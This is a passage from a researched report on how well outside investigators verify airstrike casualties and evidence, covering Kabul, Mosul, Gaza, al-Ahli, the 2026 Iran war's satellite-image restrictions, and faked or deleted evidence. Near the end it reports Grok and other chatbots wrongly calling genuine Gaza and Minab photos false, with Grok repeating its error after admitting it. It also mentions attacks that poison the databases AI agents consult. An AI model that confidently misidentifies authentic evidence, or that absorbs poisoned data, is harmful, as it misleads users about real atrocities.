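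A good first step in the Minab inquiry would be to find out when the school building first went on the target list. If that was before Project Maven began in 2017, Maven software did not put it there, and the inquiry could concentrate on why the building was still listed in 2026 and what moved it to the top on the first morning of the war.

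## How often have outside investigators been right?

Arguments about what caused a strike depend on outside investigators getting the basic facts right. Their findings are hard to grade because checking them requires independent evidence, such as an official admission, a visit to the site or a separate list of the dead. A few well-known findings have passed such a check, some have failed, and competent investigators still disagree about others.

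### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US presence in Afghanistan, an American drone followed a car around Kabul for hours and then destroyed it. US Central Command announced that the driver was linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State and that the car held explosives meant for the airport. Within two weeks, The New York Times and The Washington Post had each published an investigation casting doubt on this account, according to Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021).

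The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who had worked for an American aid group since 2006. In Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Drone Killed 10 Afghans, Including Aid Worker & 7 Kids*, the Times reporter Matthieu Aikins describes the video evidence his team reviewed. The military thought it had watched Ahmadi load explosives at an unknown compound, but the video showed him loading canisters of water at the charity's office.

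The military at first called the attack a "righteous strike", Gnych and Purkiss (2021) write for Airwars. On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, the head of Central Command admitted that it was a "tragic" mistake that had killed up to ten civilians, seven of them children.

Outside investigators' findings rarely get a better check than this, since the military had its own footage and strong reasons to defend its account. But the case was also unusually easy to investigate. The United States had announced the strike, so nobody had to prove who fired the missile, and reporters could interview people at the site. The military had said what it believed was in the car, which gave reporters a specific claim to test.

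Admissions also work as a check in only one direction, since a report that a military rejects or ignores may still be right.

### Every bomb site in three areas

*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), an investigation in The New York Times Magazine, tested the claim that the US-led coalition was bombing Islamic State in Iraq with great precision. Khan and Gopal chose three areas that Iraqi forces had recently retaken: the small town of Shura, the larger town of Qaiyara, and the crowded Aden district of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites in these areas that air strikes had hit under Islamic State rule.

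Airwars' interview *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) describes the fieldwork. The investigators went street by street, at first with a local blacksmith and later with police officers, and used before-and-after satellite images to find sites they had missed. They left out houses demolished in revenge after Islamic State left. At each site they looked for bomb fragments and for signs that fighters had used the building. They also checked every reported civilian death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

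Khan told the US broadcaster PBS that 20 of the 103 strikes, about one in five, had killed civilians, and that about half of those 20 had no discernible target nearby. The coalition reported civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or one in 157, according to Democracy Now! (2017). Khan and Gopal's rate was 31 times the official one. They counted 75 civilian deaths in the sample, and the coalition had acknowledged none of them.

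The comparison may include strikes that weren't the coalition's, because Iraq's air force was bombing the same towns. To check, Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's log. The analysts classed 30 of the 103 sites as probable coalition strikes because a logged strike lay within 50 metres, according to the extract in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018). Khan says the one-in-five rate also held for strikes identified as the coalition's, but that would be only six of the 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 per cent. Even 10 per cent would be about 15 times the official rate.

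The official rate also covers the whole country, including strikes on open ground where few civilians live, so comparing it with three towns probably exaggerates the gap. Other choices make the gap look smaller. The sample leaves out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and every strike after December 2016, when commanders closer to the front gained the power to call in strikes. Gopal adds that the coalition had better informants in this region than elsewhere in Iraq, and that the count misses children of Islamic State members because their families had fled or were in camps.

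The fieldwork also suggests that, at least in this war, remote monitors erred more by missing deaths than by recording deaths that hadn't happened. Khan recalled at least two certain matches between the sites in downtown Qaiyara and Airwars' records. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, told the reporters that his group might be seriously undercounting deaths in Iraq because local reporting there was thin.

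The coalition's log was not a reliable standard for checking investigators' findings either. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing four members of Basim Razzo's family, and posted a video of the attack that described the houses as a car-bomb factory. When Khan and Gopal asked about it, a press officer replied that the log had nothing for that date. Officials later admitted the mistake. Before publication the reporters also sent the coalition names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for every alleged death within 360 metres of a logged strike, but received no reply about any of them.

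Four years later, the military's own files provided some confirmation. The New York Times obtained confidential Pentagon assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. According to the newspaper's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, the assessments showed deeply flawed intelligence and rushed, often imprecise targeting. This supports Khan and Gopal's general finding but does not test their rate.

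### Matching names in Gaza

Airwars researchers named 2,993 people killed in almost 350 incidents in the first 17 days of the war in Gaza, according to the Irish Examiner's *Nearly 3,000 Palestinians killed in first days of Gaza war named*. Most of the names came from Facebook posts by relatives and friends. The researchers then looked for each name on the Gaza health ministry's first list, which had about 7,000 entries, and found 2,236 of them (74.7 per cent).

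The people on both lists almost certainly died, since a relative on Facebook and a ministry clerk are unlikely to have invented the same person. A match does not show who killed them or whether they were civilians. Airwars may have been wrong about some of the other 757 names, or the ministry may not have recorded those deaths.

Match rates also vary a lot between incidents. Airwars' *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* gives five examples. For a strike on the Muhaisen family's home in Gaza City, 17 of 18 names matched, but for one near al-Fakhoura school in the north, only 11 of 38 did.

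Statisticians can use the overlap to estimate how many deaths both lists missed, a method called capture–recapture. If Airwars' names were a fair sample of all the dead, the ministry had recorded about 75 per cent of them, and the total would be roughly 9,400 given the ministry's 7,000 names. But families who post about a death may be more likely to have taken the body to a hospital, in which case both lists miss the same people and the true total is higher.

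In *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version with three lists that allowed for such connections. They estimated that 64,260 people had died from injuries by 30 June 2024 and that the ministry had missed 41 per cent of these deaths. Over that longer period, only 54 per cent of the names from social media (1,721 of 3,190) were also on the ministry's list. The statistician Michael Spagat had praised the ministry's first list, but in *Tracking Gaza's war death toll* (Spagat, 2024) he wrote that later ones were worse. The 75 per cent match therefore applies only to October 2023.

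Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so that study was not fully independent of the official count. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, avoided this problem by asking families directly. Interviewers visited 2,000 households around the turn of 2025 and recorded what had happened to 9,729 people who had lived in them before the war. From these answers, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a margin of error from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure of 49,090 was 34.7 per cent lower.

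The survey's interviewers could not enter the north, Gaza City or Rafah, so they relied on displaced people to represent those areas. They also could not interview families with no survivors. Still, most of the evidence now suggests that the ministry's list is incomplete rather than inflated. An expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Israeli Analysis Affirms Gaza Health Ministry's Official Palestinian Death Count* put discrepancies in the list at around 1 per cent. Most of the 757 unmatched names are therefore more likely to be people the ministry missed than mistakes by Airwars.

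Airwars has also checked some of its locations against strike footage released by Israel's military. According to Middle East Eye, it geolocated the footage and found 17 incidents in the first month in which the footage matched the exact place where Airwars had recorded civilian harm. But Airwars was looking for matches, and without a count of its attempts, the 17 don't give a success rate.

### The al-Ahli hospital explosion

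On 17 October 2023, an explosion killed many people sheltering in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. The health ministry blamed Israel, and Israel's military blamed a misfired rocket from the armed group Islamic Jihad. Several experienced teams examined much the same public material and reached different conclusions.

| Who | Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earshot, Forensic Architecture and al-Haq, October 2023 | The munition came from the east, and a phone call that Israel released was manipulated | Sound in a verified video; the recording of the call |
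| The New York Times, October 2023 | A video Israel cited showed a missile launched from Israel, which exploded at least 3.2 km away | Comparison of videos |
| Human Rights Watch, November 2023 | Apparently a rocket of a type Palestinian groups commonly use; launcher unknown | Crater, fireball, sound, damage, witnesses |
| Forensic Architecture, February 2024 | Disputes Israel's claim that rockets fired from Gaza led to the explosion | A new investigation |

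Human Rights Watch (2023) reasoned largely by elimination. The crater measured about 90 by 60 centimetres and was at most 40 centimetres deep, far too small for the large bombs Israel was dropping. It lacked the marks of an artillery shell fired at a low angle, and the holes around it did not form the regular pattern left by missiles such as the Hellfire. A large fireball and burnt-out cars suggested that rocket fuel had ignited.

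The groups disagree mainly about where the munition came from. Human Rights Watch found that Palestinian fighters had launched a barrage about five kilometres south-west of the hospital 43 seconds before the explosion, but could not tell whether those rockets flew over it. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023) reports a rival analysis by Forensic Architecture, the sound specialists Earshot and the Palestinian rights group al-Haq, which concluded that the munition came from the east. If so, that barrage is an unlikely source. But working out direction from a phone recording is difficult in a city, where buildings reflect sound.

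Some of these findings are compatible. Human Rights Watch also concluded that the object exploding in mid-air in the videos was probably an Israeli interceptor, too far away to have caused the blast. This agrees with the Times finding, which Middle East Eye's *Human Rights Watch calls for impartial investigation into al-Ahli hospital blast* summarises, and removes one piece of evidence for a misfire without showing that Israel hit the hospital. The New Arab's *Report disputes Israel claims about al-Ahli hospital bombing* (2024) similarly describes Forensic Architecture's later work as a challenge to two specific Israeli claims.

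The public evidence points to a rocket rather than a large Israeli bomb, but it is still unclear who fired it. Fragments would probably identify the weapon, but a witness said that interior ministry staff had taken all the shrapnel away, and a Hamas official later claimed that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". In an earlier case, in Jabalya in May 2021, Human Rights Watch was able to conclude that a misfired rocket had killed seven civilians, but it had visited the site and examined fragments as well as video.

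Even the death toll is uncertain. The ministry reported 471 dead, and the director of the hospital that received the victims said about 250. A US intelligence report cited by VOA put the number at the low end of 100 to 300. Human Rights Watch reviewed photographs that showed between 65 and 75 bodies.

### A quarry in Yemen and a workshop in Kyiv

In early April 2025 an amateur analyst, apparently based in the Netherlands, looked at satellite images of a quarry near Sana'a and posted on X that the quarry was an underground Houthi base. On 28 April US aircraft bombed the coordinates, reportedly killing eight civilians in their homes. She apologised, called it "a very severe mistake" and posted proof of a €500 donation to charity.

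Drop Site News' *Pentagon May Have Drawn on Anonymous Social Media Accounts* describes how the error happened. The analyst had privately marked the site as only "possible", but the public post left out this doubt. She had also relied partly on another anonymous account, hostile to the Houthis, that claimed to have found a missile launcher there. A journal published at the US military academy at West Point cited her earlier work in 2024, so carelessness or inexperience alone does not explain the error.

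Nobody has shown that the US military used the post. Targeting staff may have misread the same images themselves, and the Pentagon did not answer Drop Site's question. Either way, the analyst got the coordinates right but was wrong about what the place was for.

Outside investigators correctly located a workshop in Kyiv that repaired captured Russian vehicles. On 7 April 2022 the Ukrainian TV channel 1+1 broadcast a report from inside it. A week later Rybar, a pro-Russian Telegram channel with more than half a million followers, posted the building's exact coordinates and called it worth "several missiles". On 16 April a missile destroyed the workshop and killed at least three people.

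In *Killer Coordinates*, Dorjbayar, Mehta and colleagues (2022) retraced how Rybar could have found the site. Ukraine has only a few large tank factories, and old photographs of their interiors are online. The wall colour, window size and ceiling height pointed to the Kyiv Armoured Plant, and satellite images narrowed the search to one long building with white beams.

Rybar took credit for the strike, but a propagandist's claim is weak evidence. The factory was well known, and Russian intelligence may have found the workshop without help. The two-day gap makes a connection plausible but doesn't establish it. By then Rybar had published over 150 sets of coordinates. A proper test would compare how many of those places Russia hit with how many it would have hit anyway.

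### Why nobody can give an accuracy rate

Researchers could measure the radar software's error rates on buildings that analysts had already labelled, but nobody has a comparable set of investigations with known answers.

Investigators also choose cases because something looks wrong. Suppose an air force carries out 10,000 strikes and 500 of them kill civilians by mistake. Investigators examine 100 strikes that neighbours have complained about and confirm 90 mistakes. The error rate is 90 per cent in their sample but 5 per cent across all strikes. Khan and Gopal avoided this selection bias by visiting every site in their three areas, including those where the bombs had hit Islamic State fighters.

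The same selection makes investigators look more accurate than they are, because groups tend to publish the cases they can solve, usually those with plenty of footage, and drop the rest.

Outside investigators' findings can seldom be checked independently. Suppose a group has published 100 findings, and others have been able to check 20 of them and confirmed 18. Its accuracy on the checked findings is 90 per cent, but its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 18 per cent, if the other 80 are all wrong, to 98 per cent, if they are all right. For a careful group, the true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, but the checked findings are not typical, because officials are more likely to concede a case when the evidence is overwhelming.

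Agreement between groups is weaker evidence of accuracy when they share sources, so it can't replace checking their findings. If three newsrooms each got one case in five wrong, all three would be wrong together in about one case in 125 if their errors were unrelated, but in one case in five if they relied on the same mislabelled videos. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* compared lists of people killed in the protests but could not establish that two of the lists, from a doctors' union and a volunteer memorial project, were independent, because both had drawn on social media.

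Finally, nobody counts retractions. The analyst who misread the quarry apologised in public, but an anonymous account can delete a bad post and keep posting. Airwars' "discounted" grade shows how often its sources were wrong and doesn't measure Airwars' own errors.

### Which claims hold up best

These cases, together with Minab, are too few and too hand-picked for a percentage, but they do give a rough ranking.

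| Type of claim | How it has held up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Best | Kyiv workshop; 17 Gaza locations that match Israeli footage |
| Time | Well, if there is video | Al-Ahli, timed to the minute |
| Weapon type | Well with fragments, less well without | Tomahawk at Minab; no firm identification at al-Ahli |
| Names of the dead | Well, though lists are incomplete | Gaza name match |
| What a site or vehicle was used for | Mixed | Right in Kabul, wrong at the Yemeni quarry |
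| Who fired | Depends on who else had the weapon | Disputed at al-Ahli |
| Intent, and the cause of an error | Worst | Usually only the attacker has the records |

Outside investigators have been right most often about location, partly because anyone can repeat the work. A reader who doubts a geolocation can open the same satellite image and compare the same windows. Claims about what a commander was thinking can't be checked this way.

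Another strike in Yemen, in April 2025, hit a detention centre in Sa'ada and killed nearly 70 African migrants. Munitions experts identified the American-made GBU-39, a precision bomb, from photographs of fragments. Israel had also used that type in Yemen, so the weapon alone did not prove who had dropped it. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal specialist, told Drop Site he thought the attackers had meant to hit the building, because several precision bombs had struck it.

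That is a reasonable inference about where the bombs were aimed, but the attackers may not have known that migrants were inside. Saudi forces had bombed the same centre in 2022 and the Red Cross had been visiting it, so Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group would have expected it to be on a no-strike list. He thought the military might also have been willing to accept the deaths, and the fragments are consistent with either explanation.

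Causes are almost as hard to establish, though the Kabul strike is a partial exception. Officials had described what they thought they saw, so reporters could show that the military had mistaken water for explosives. But the reporters could not tell from the outside why people who had watched the car for hours made that mistake, or whether software had influenced them.

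## What happens when evidence is withheld, deleted or faked?

The reporters who overturned the US military's account of the Kabul strike had video and could visit a charity office. Investigators working from a distance depend on what satellite companies, social media platforms and frightened witnesses let them see. During the 2026 war in Iran they had less material than usual, and the shortage also made it easier for false material to spread.

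### Who controls satellite images

American companies sell most of the sharpest satellite images on the open market, and The National (2026) describes their position as close to a monopoly. Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites that photograph most of the world's land once a day. Vantor, formerly Maxar, sells sharper pictures and gives some to newsrooms free. The US government is the largest customer of these companies, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). That article summarises a New York Times opinion piece co-written by Ollie Ballinger, who developed the radar method described earlier.

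Since 1992 every American satellite operator has needed a federal licence, which allows the government to order it to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as "shutter control". CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, the constitutional protection against censoring the press in advance largely doesn't apply. A 2020 revision of the rules limits restrictions to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

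The US government has never formally used this power. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in detail. In 2026 the government asked companies to hold images back. A company can refuse such a request, but that is hard when the government is its biggest customer. Nobody has to show that a voluntary restriction is as small or as short as possible.

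### What Planet and Vantor restricted in 2026

Planet tightened its rules three times in a month:

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images by four days | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 9 to 11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days | Added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, back to 8 March | Most of the Middle East, including Lebanon, Israel and Gaza |
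| Early July | Reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March | The archive of the war |

Most of these dates come from CJR. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates the note about the 14-day delay to 9 March, two days earlier than CJR does. Planet would not specify the area of the April block, so BBC journalists inferred it from what they could still open, as reported in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*. The July figure comes from Кенер's (2026) *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, a report for an Israeli news site. In late November, Militarnyi still described access as only partly restored.

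Vantor's restrictions are harder to date because the company presents them as standing policy. It has long refused to distribute images of US or allied bases. In a statement quoted by SpaceWar in March, it said it might limit who could order new images, or buy old ones, of areas where allied forces were operating or adversaries were attacking. In April it told Breaking Defense (2026) that it was slowing the release of its free news images of the Persian Gulf.

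Planet's and Vantor's accounts of the government's role don't fit together well. In March both denied that any government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the region (Shakil, 2026, for Reuters). But Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request. The Pentagon declined to answer questions about it.

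The official reason was that Iran might use the images to target American and allied troops. This is a serious concern, but CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran had its own satellite images and, according to several news organisations, got others from China. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for a delay but thought two weeks was enough to address that risk. He suspected that the indefinite block had more to do with embarrassment.

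Lair's argument isn't quite complete, because an attacker can still use an old image to see which radars it has destroyed and which it needs to hit again. But the American public can use the same image to see how much damage American bases suffered, and reporters had already shown more damage than the administration admitted. Neither keeping that information from attackers nor keeping it from the public explains very well why the block covered Gaza.

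The Minab strike happened early enough to avoid most of these restrictions. It took place on 28 February, and Amnesty's image of the ruins dates from 4 March, two days before Planet's first delay. If missiles had hit the school on 25 March, the 14-day rule would have held back Planet's pictures until 8 April, and the indefinite block would have applied before then. Investigators would have waited until July, more than three months, unless Planet made an exception, whereas excavators were at work on the real site within four days of the strike.

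A company may later release images it has withheld, as Planet did. Vantor's limits on ordering new images could do more permanent damage, because high-resolution satellites usually photograph a place because someone has asked them to. If nobody was allowed to order images of a place, the archive may have none to release.

### What could replace them

Newsrooms with money bought images elsewhere. CJR reports that Airbus, in France, charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image, and that resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer images from other countries' satellites. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. So a government that wants images for targeting can probably still get them, while a small human rights group may not be able to pay.

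Free images from the European Union's Copernicus Sentinel satellites replaced some of what was lost. Reporters used them to show the destruction of whole towns in southern Lebanon, tankers apparently loading at Iran's main oil terminal, and a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres. Bellingcat released its radar damage map on 7 April, three days after Planet's indefinite block, according to MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through*. But Sentinel images are too coarse to show the painted walls and separate gates that identified the Minab building as a school.

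The free images were also slower than usual. In Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, Bellingcat's technology officer compared when the satellites took their pictures with when the public could download them. He found 24-hour delays in four regions:

| Region | Start of delay | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Red Sea | Spring 2025 | Sentinel-2 only |
| Gulf of Aden and western Arabian Sea | Spring 2025 | Sentinel-2 only |
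| Eastern Mediterranean, Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 28 March 2026 | Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 |
| Gulf of Oman | 15 July 2026 | Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 |

The EU announced only the last of these. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) states that the United States asked for the delay on 26 May. Its annex lists the corners of an area of roughly 100,000 square kilometres of open sea. Two weeks later the Council declared the decision void, but the delay continued. AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" in November, a week after Bellingcat's article, but did not confirm where they applied.

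A day's delay does little harm to an inquiry that takes months, but it matters more to a reporter who wants to check a claim before it spreads. The secrecy is more worrying, because an investigator who doesn't know about a delay might blame the lack of a new image on clouds or a missed pass.

### Deleted posts and closed platforms

Social media companies remove violent videos under their own rules, often with software that cannot distinguish footage of a war crime from a recruitment film. In 2020 Human Rights Watch rechecked the posts cited in its own reports, mostly about Syria, and found that 619 of 5,396, or 11 per cent, had disappeared. The true loss is probably larger, because nobody can count the videos that disappeared before a researcher saw them.

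Searching has become harder too. X ended free access to its data feed in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and academics follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Investigators can still search by hand, but they find fewer of the obscure accounts where the first picture of an event often appears.

The usual defence is to archive everything immediately, as the Yemen team described earlier did. An archived copy saves the picture but may lose the replies, the uploader's other posts and the chance to contact the uploader. Some people delete their own posts because they are afraid, and archivists then have to choose between keeping the evidence and protecting the person who posted it.

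### Iran's shutdown and the witnesses

After protests began in December 2025, Iran's authorities cut off most of the internet in the new year and kept foreign reporters out. By May, CJR was calling the shutdown the longest near-total blackout in history. Gulf governments detained dozens of people to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks. In April, an NPR article carried by Michigan Public (2026) described how investigators were trying to confirm events in Iran without the usual flow of phone videos or recent satellite images.

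A few videos still got out. Nilo Tabrizy, the journalist who examined the first claims about Minab for New Lines Magazine, recalls in Democracy Now!'s *Who Bombed Girls’ School in Iran?* that she saw a video of the ruined school at about 3 p.m. Iranian time, less than four hours after the strike. She could match the building to satellite images, but she couldn't reach eyewitnesses or the victims' families.

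In *What bastard builds a school inside a military base?*, the Russian investigative outlet The Insider tried another way to find witnesses. It worked with Vox Harbor, a project that analyses Telegram posts, to find people who had been writing about life in the area long before the strike. One man had joined 55 groups and written more than 16,000 messages since May 2022. Another had spent over a year posting the results of Minab's sports team. A propagandist can open an account in a minute, but is unlikely to have spent the year before the strike discussing a provincial team's matches.

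Checking a source's history shows where a person lives more reliably than it shows whether the person is right. The man with 16,000 messages blamed Israel for the strike, and several of the others said the school was inside the base, although satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. They may have been repeating what everyone in town believed, or describing who owned the building.

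The Insider flagged one account as weak because it was three months old and had never mentioned Minab before. It missed a problem with another account, which the article says was registered in June 2025 even though it quotes messages from that account dated December 2024 and January 2025. At least one of those dates must be wrong. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy because The Insider withheld the usernames to protect the residents. That was probably the right decision, but it means readers have to trust The Insider's check.

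### Altered satellite images

Forgers alter satellite images as well as ordinary photographs. *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (וולמן, 2026), a feature for the Israeli news site ynet, describes AI-manipulated pictures and dummy targets in the Iran war. Dummy targets are awkward for investigators because the picture is authentic and only the object in it is fake.

The best-documented altered images are older and concern flight MH17, Bellingcat's first big case. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers missing from their base on the day the airliner was shot down. In 2015 Bellingcat concluded that the ministry had misdated and altered the pictures. It relied partly on error level analysis, which looks for parts of an image that have lost more or less detail in compression than the rest. A German image analyst, Jens Kriese, told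 Der Spiegel that this was little better than reading tea leaves.

Bellingcat then bought a commercial image of the base from the day of the crash. The vegetation and worn ground in the Russian pictures did not match it, and the pictures appeared to show the base weeks earlier. This was much stronger evidence than the compression test, because anyone could buy the image and compare it with the Russian pictures.

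The best defence against a doctored image is still a second satellite's image of the same place, because a forger who erases a hangar from one picture can't erase it from the archive of a company in another country. In spring 2026 the Washington Post used this method to check images of damaged US bases that Iranian state-affiliated media had released. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the newspaper's reporters identified the locations shown in 128 Iranian images and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. According to CJR, they also overlaid the Iranian images on the last high-resolution images Planet had released.

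The Iranian pictures appeared genuine, and the Post found 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US sites, far more than Washington had acknowledged. Sentinel-2 images can confirm that a large building has burned down, but they might not expose a forger who added a hole to an intact roof or removed a single vehicle. The US restrictions had left the reporters relying on Iran's pictures to count the damage. One of them, Evan Hill, told CJR that Planet's recent images would have given them full confidence.

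### Old pictures and video games

The easiest way to fake evidence is to put the wrong date on a real picture. In late September 2026, posts and news articles spread the claim that Google had updated its satellite images of Gaza. Godin (2026), in *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins*, reported that the images were not entirely new, and Bellingcat obtained more recent ones. One of the posts Godin links to came from Amnesty International's account, so even experienced organisations can spread such claims. The ruins were real, but an investigator who assumed the pictures were current would get the timing of the destruction wrong and could miss whatever had happened since.

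Fake evidence can also come from video games. In November 2022 Bohemia Interactive, the Czech studio behind the military game Arma 3, complained that people were passing off clips from the game as footage from Ukraine and other wars. It published a list of signs that a clip may be fake, including low resolution, a shaky camera, darkness and missing sound.

Real footage shot by a terrified person with a cheap phone at night can show those signs too. A better test is to look for the earliest copy of the clip, usually by searching the web for matching frames, and then to geolocate it. A picture that was online last year can't show this year's strike. But searching for copies won't expose a clip newly recorded from a video game, and geolocation may fail if the footage shows tracer fire in a dark sky. In that case the investigator needs the original file or the person who made it.

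### Impersonators and floods of fake tips

Some deception targets investigators themselves. In October 2023 a fake BBC video claimed that Bellingcat had found evidence of Ukraine supplying weapons to Hamas. Bellingcat had found no such evidence, and its founder and a BBC journalist both said the video was fake. The forger used the reputations of both organisations. Anyone could have checked either one's website, but few people who see a clip on their phone do that.

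A forger can also misrepresent the source of a claim. After the Minab strike, a prominent X user cited a Telegram channel to say that the Iranian state had already accepted responsibility. Tabrizy found that the channel belonged to supporters of Iran's former monarchy, and checking its earlier posts was enough to show this. A forger could defeat that check by taking over an old account or running a believable one for years.

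Operation Overload, which the Finnish company Check First and the research group Reset Tech described in 2024, was a pro-Russian attempt to waste investigators' time. Its operators made fake news stories, sent them to more than 800 organisations, mostly newsrooms and fact-checkers, and asked the recipients to verify them. Journalists who checked a fake lost time, and any correction they published exposed more people to the story.

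Suppose a team can check 20 tips a day and normally receives 20 genuine ones. If someone adds 180 fakes that look the same and the team picks at random, it will check only two genuine tips on average. If the team first applies a quick filter that rejects 90 per cent of the fakes and mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the genuine tips, 18 of each remain, and it can check about 10 genuine ones. Even with the filter, the attacker has halved the number of genuine tips the team checks, with almost no effort.

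AI agents could do some of the sorting, but nobody knows how they would cope with an attack. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agents for open-source work only in conditions without attacks, although other studies had already documented ways to attack them, such as planting false entries in the databases they consult. An agent that reads every tip might accept false ones faster than a tired journalist would.

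### Chatbots that call real pictures false

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. On 2 August 2025 an AFP photographer, Omar al-Qattaa, took a picture of an emaciated nine-year-old girl, Mariam Dawwas, in Gaza City. Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly identified it as a picture of a girl in Yemen in 2018. Its replies acknowledged the mistake when users objected, but it gave the same wrong answer the next day.

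Chatbots also wrongly told users that genuine pictures from Minab were false. The best-known image, an aerial view of rows of small graves, was claimed to be from Pakistan, but journalists at the BBC and The New York Times verified that it showed Minab.

A chatbot probably mistakes a new picture for an old one because it relies on resemblance. A picture of a starving child or a row of graves looks like thousands of others in the chatbot's training data, and the older ones have had more time to collect captions. People who never wanted to believe the picture then cite the chatbot's confident answer as evidence against it.

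Investigators can counter false claims about an image by tracing it to its source. AFP had the photographer, the date and the original file for its picture of Mariam Dawwas, which should have settled the argument about it. An anonymous resident of Minab, posting through a gap in the blackout, can't provide any of these without risking arrest. Investigators then have to match the graves in the picture to a cemetery on a satellite image, which takes hours, while a chatbot produces an answer in seconds.

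### True evidence called fake

Officials can benefit from doubt about whether footage is real without faking anything. In September 2025, after reporters asked about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, President Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already confirmed that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

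During the Minab dispute, Defence Secretary Hegseth rejected the investigators' method. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes him: "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." He said the strike was still under investigation. That answer is harder to refute than a claim of forgery because he did not dispute a particular picture that investigators could check.

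Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing true reports of a scandal as misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, people read or watched a report of a politician's scandal, then saw the politician's response. Calling the report misinformation won back some support when the report was text, but not when it was video. The researchers ran the experiments when convincing fake videos were still hard to make, so such denials may work better against video now.

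Investigators can respond by publishing their work, including links and satellite images with the matching features marked. This persuades people who are willing to look at it. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that without recent images investigators have to qualify their findings more carefully at first. Officials can easily dismiss a finding qualified with "probably", and satellite restrictions make such findings more common in the days when people form their opinions.

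### When a real event becomes propaganda

The Minab strike did kill people, and Iran's government used it from the first day. The early toll of 168 proved too high, but mourning ceremonies, songs and speeches had been built around it. This gave officials a reason to keep the number and grieving families a reason not to dispute it in public.

The propaganda also affected people who distrusted it. Tabrizy was surprised by how quickly some of them doubted the strike, or treated any mention of dead civilians as a government talking point. An inflated total, a staged interview or a suspicious missile fragment can make a reader reject an event that did happen, so Iran's exaggeration may have helped its opponents.

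Errors in testimony are harder to correct than errors in a total. A father who speaks with a government-linked camera crew in the room may tell the truth about his son but leave out what he thinks of the Revolutionary Guard. Another witness may unknowingly add a detail from television to what he saw. Investigators can best guard against these problems by interviewing people separately and in private, soon after the event, and comparing the details that nobody has a political reason to change, such as the time of a phone call. Iran's shutdown made nearly all of that impossible.

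Victims' names are harder to fake than a total, which a single official can invent, because each false name needs a family, a school photograph and a funeral to support it. This is why Airwars could reach a count of 157 from individual records while the official figure was changing. Even so, a government that controls the hospitals, the cemetery and the press could leave out victims whose families it dislikes, and a researcher abroad would have no easy way to notice.

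Iran's satellite images of US bases were propaganda of the same kind. Iran's release left out ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Post's reporters found in older Planet images. Iran also had no reason to publish pictures of missiles that missed, so the collection is useful for counting damage but not for working out how accurate the missiles were.

### How well people and software spot fakes

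People are poor at spotting AI-generated material by eye. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi, Schröter and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers, and *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman, Torres Vega and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online quiz run by Microsoft. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested detection software on fakes that had circulated online in 2024.

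| Study | Who or what judged | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
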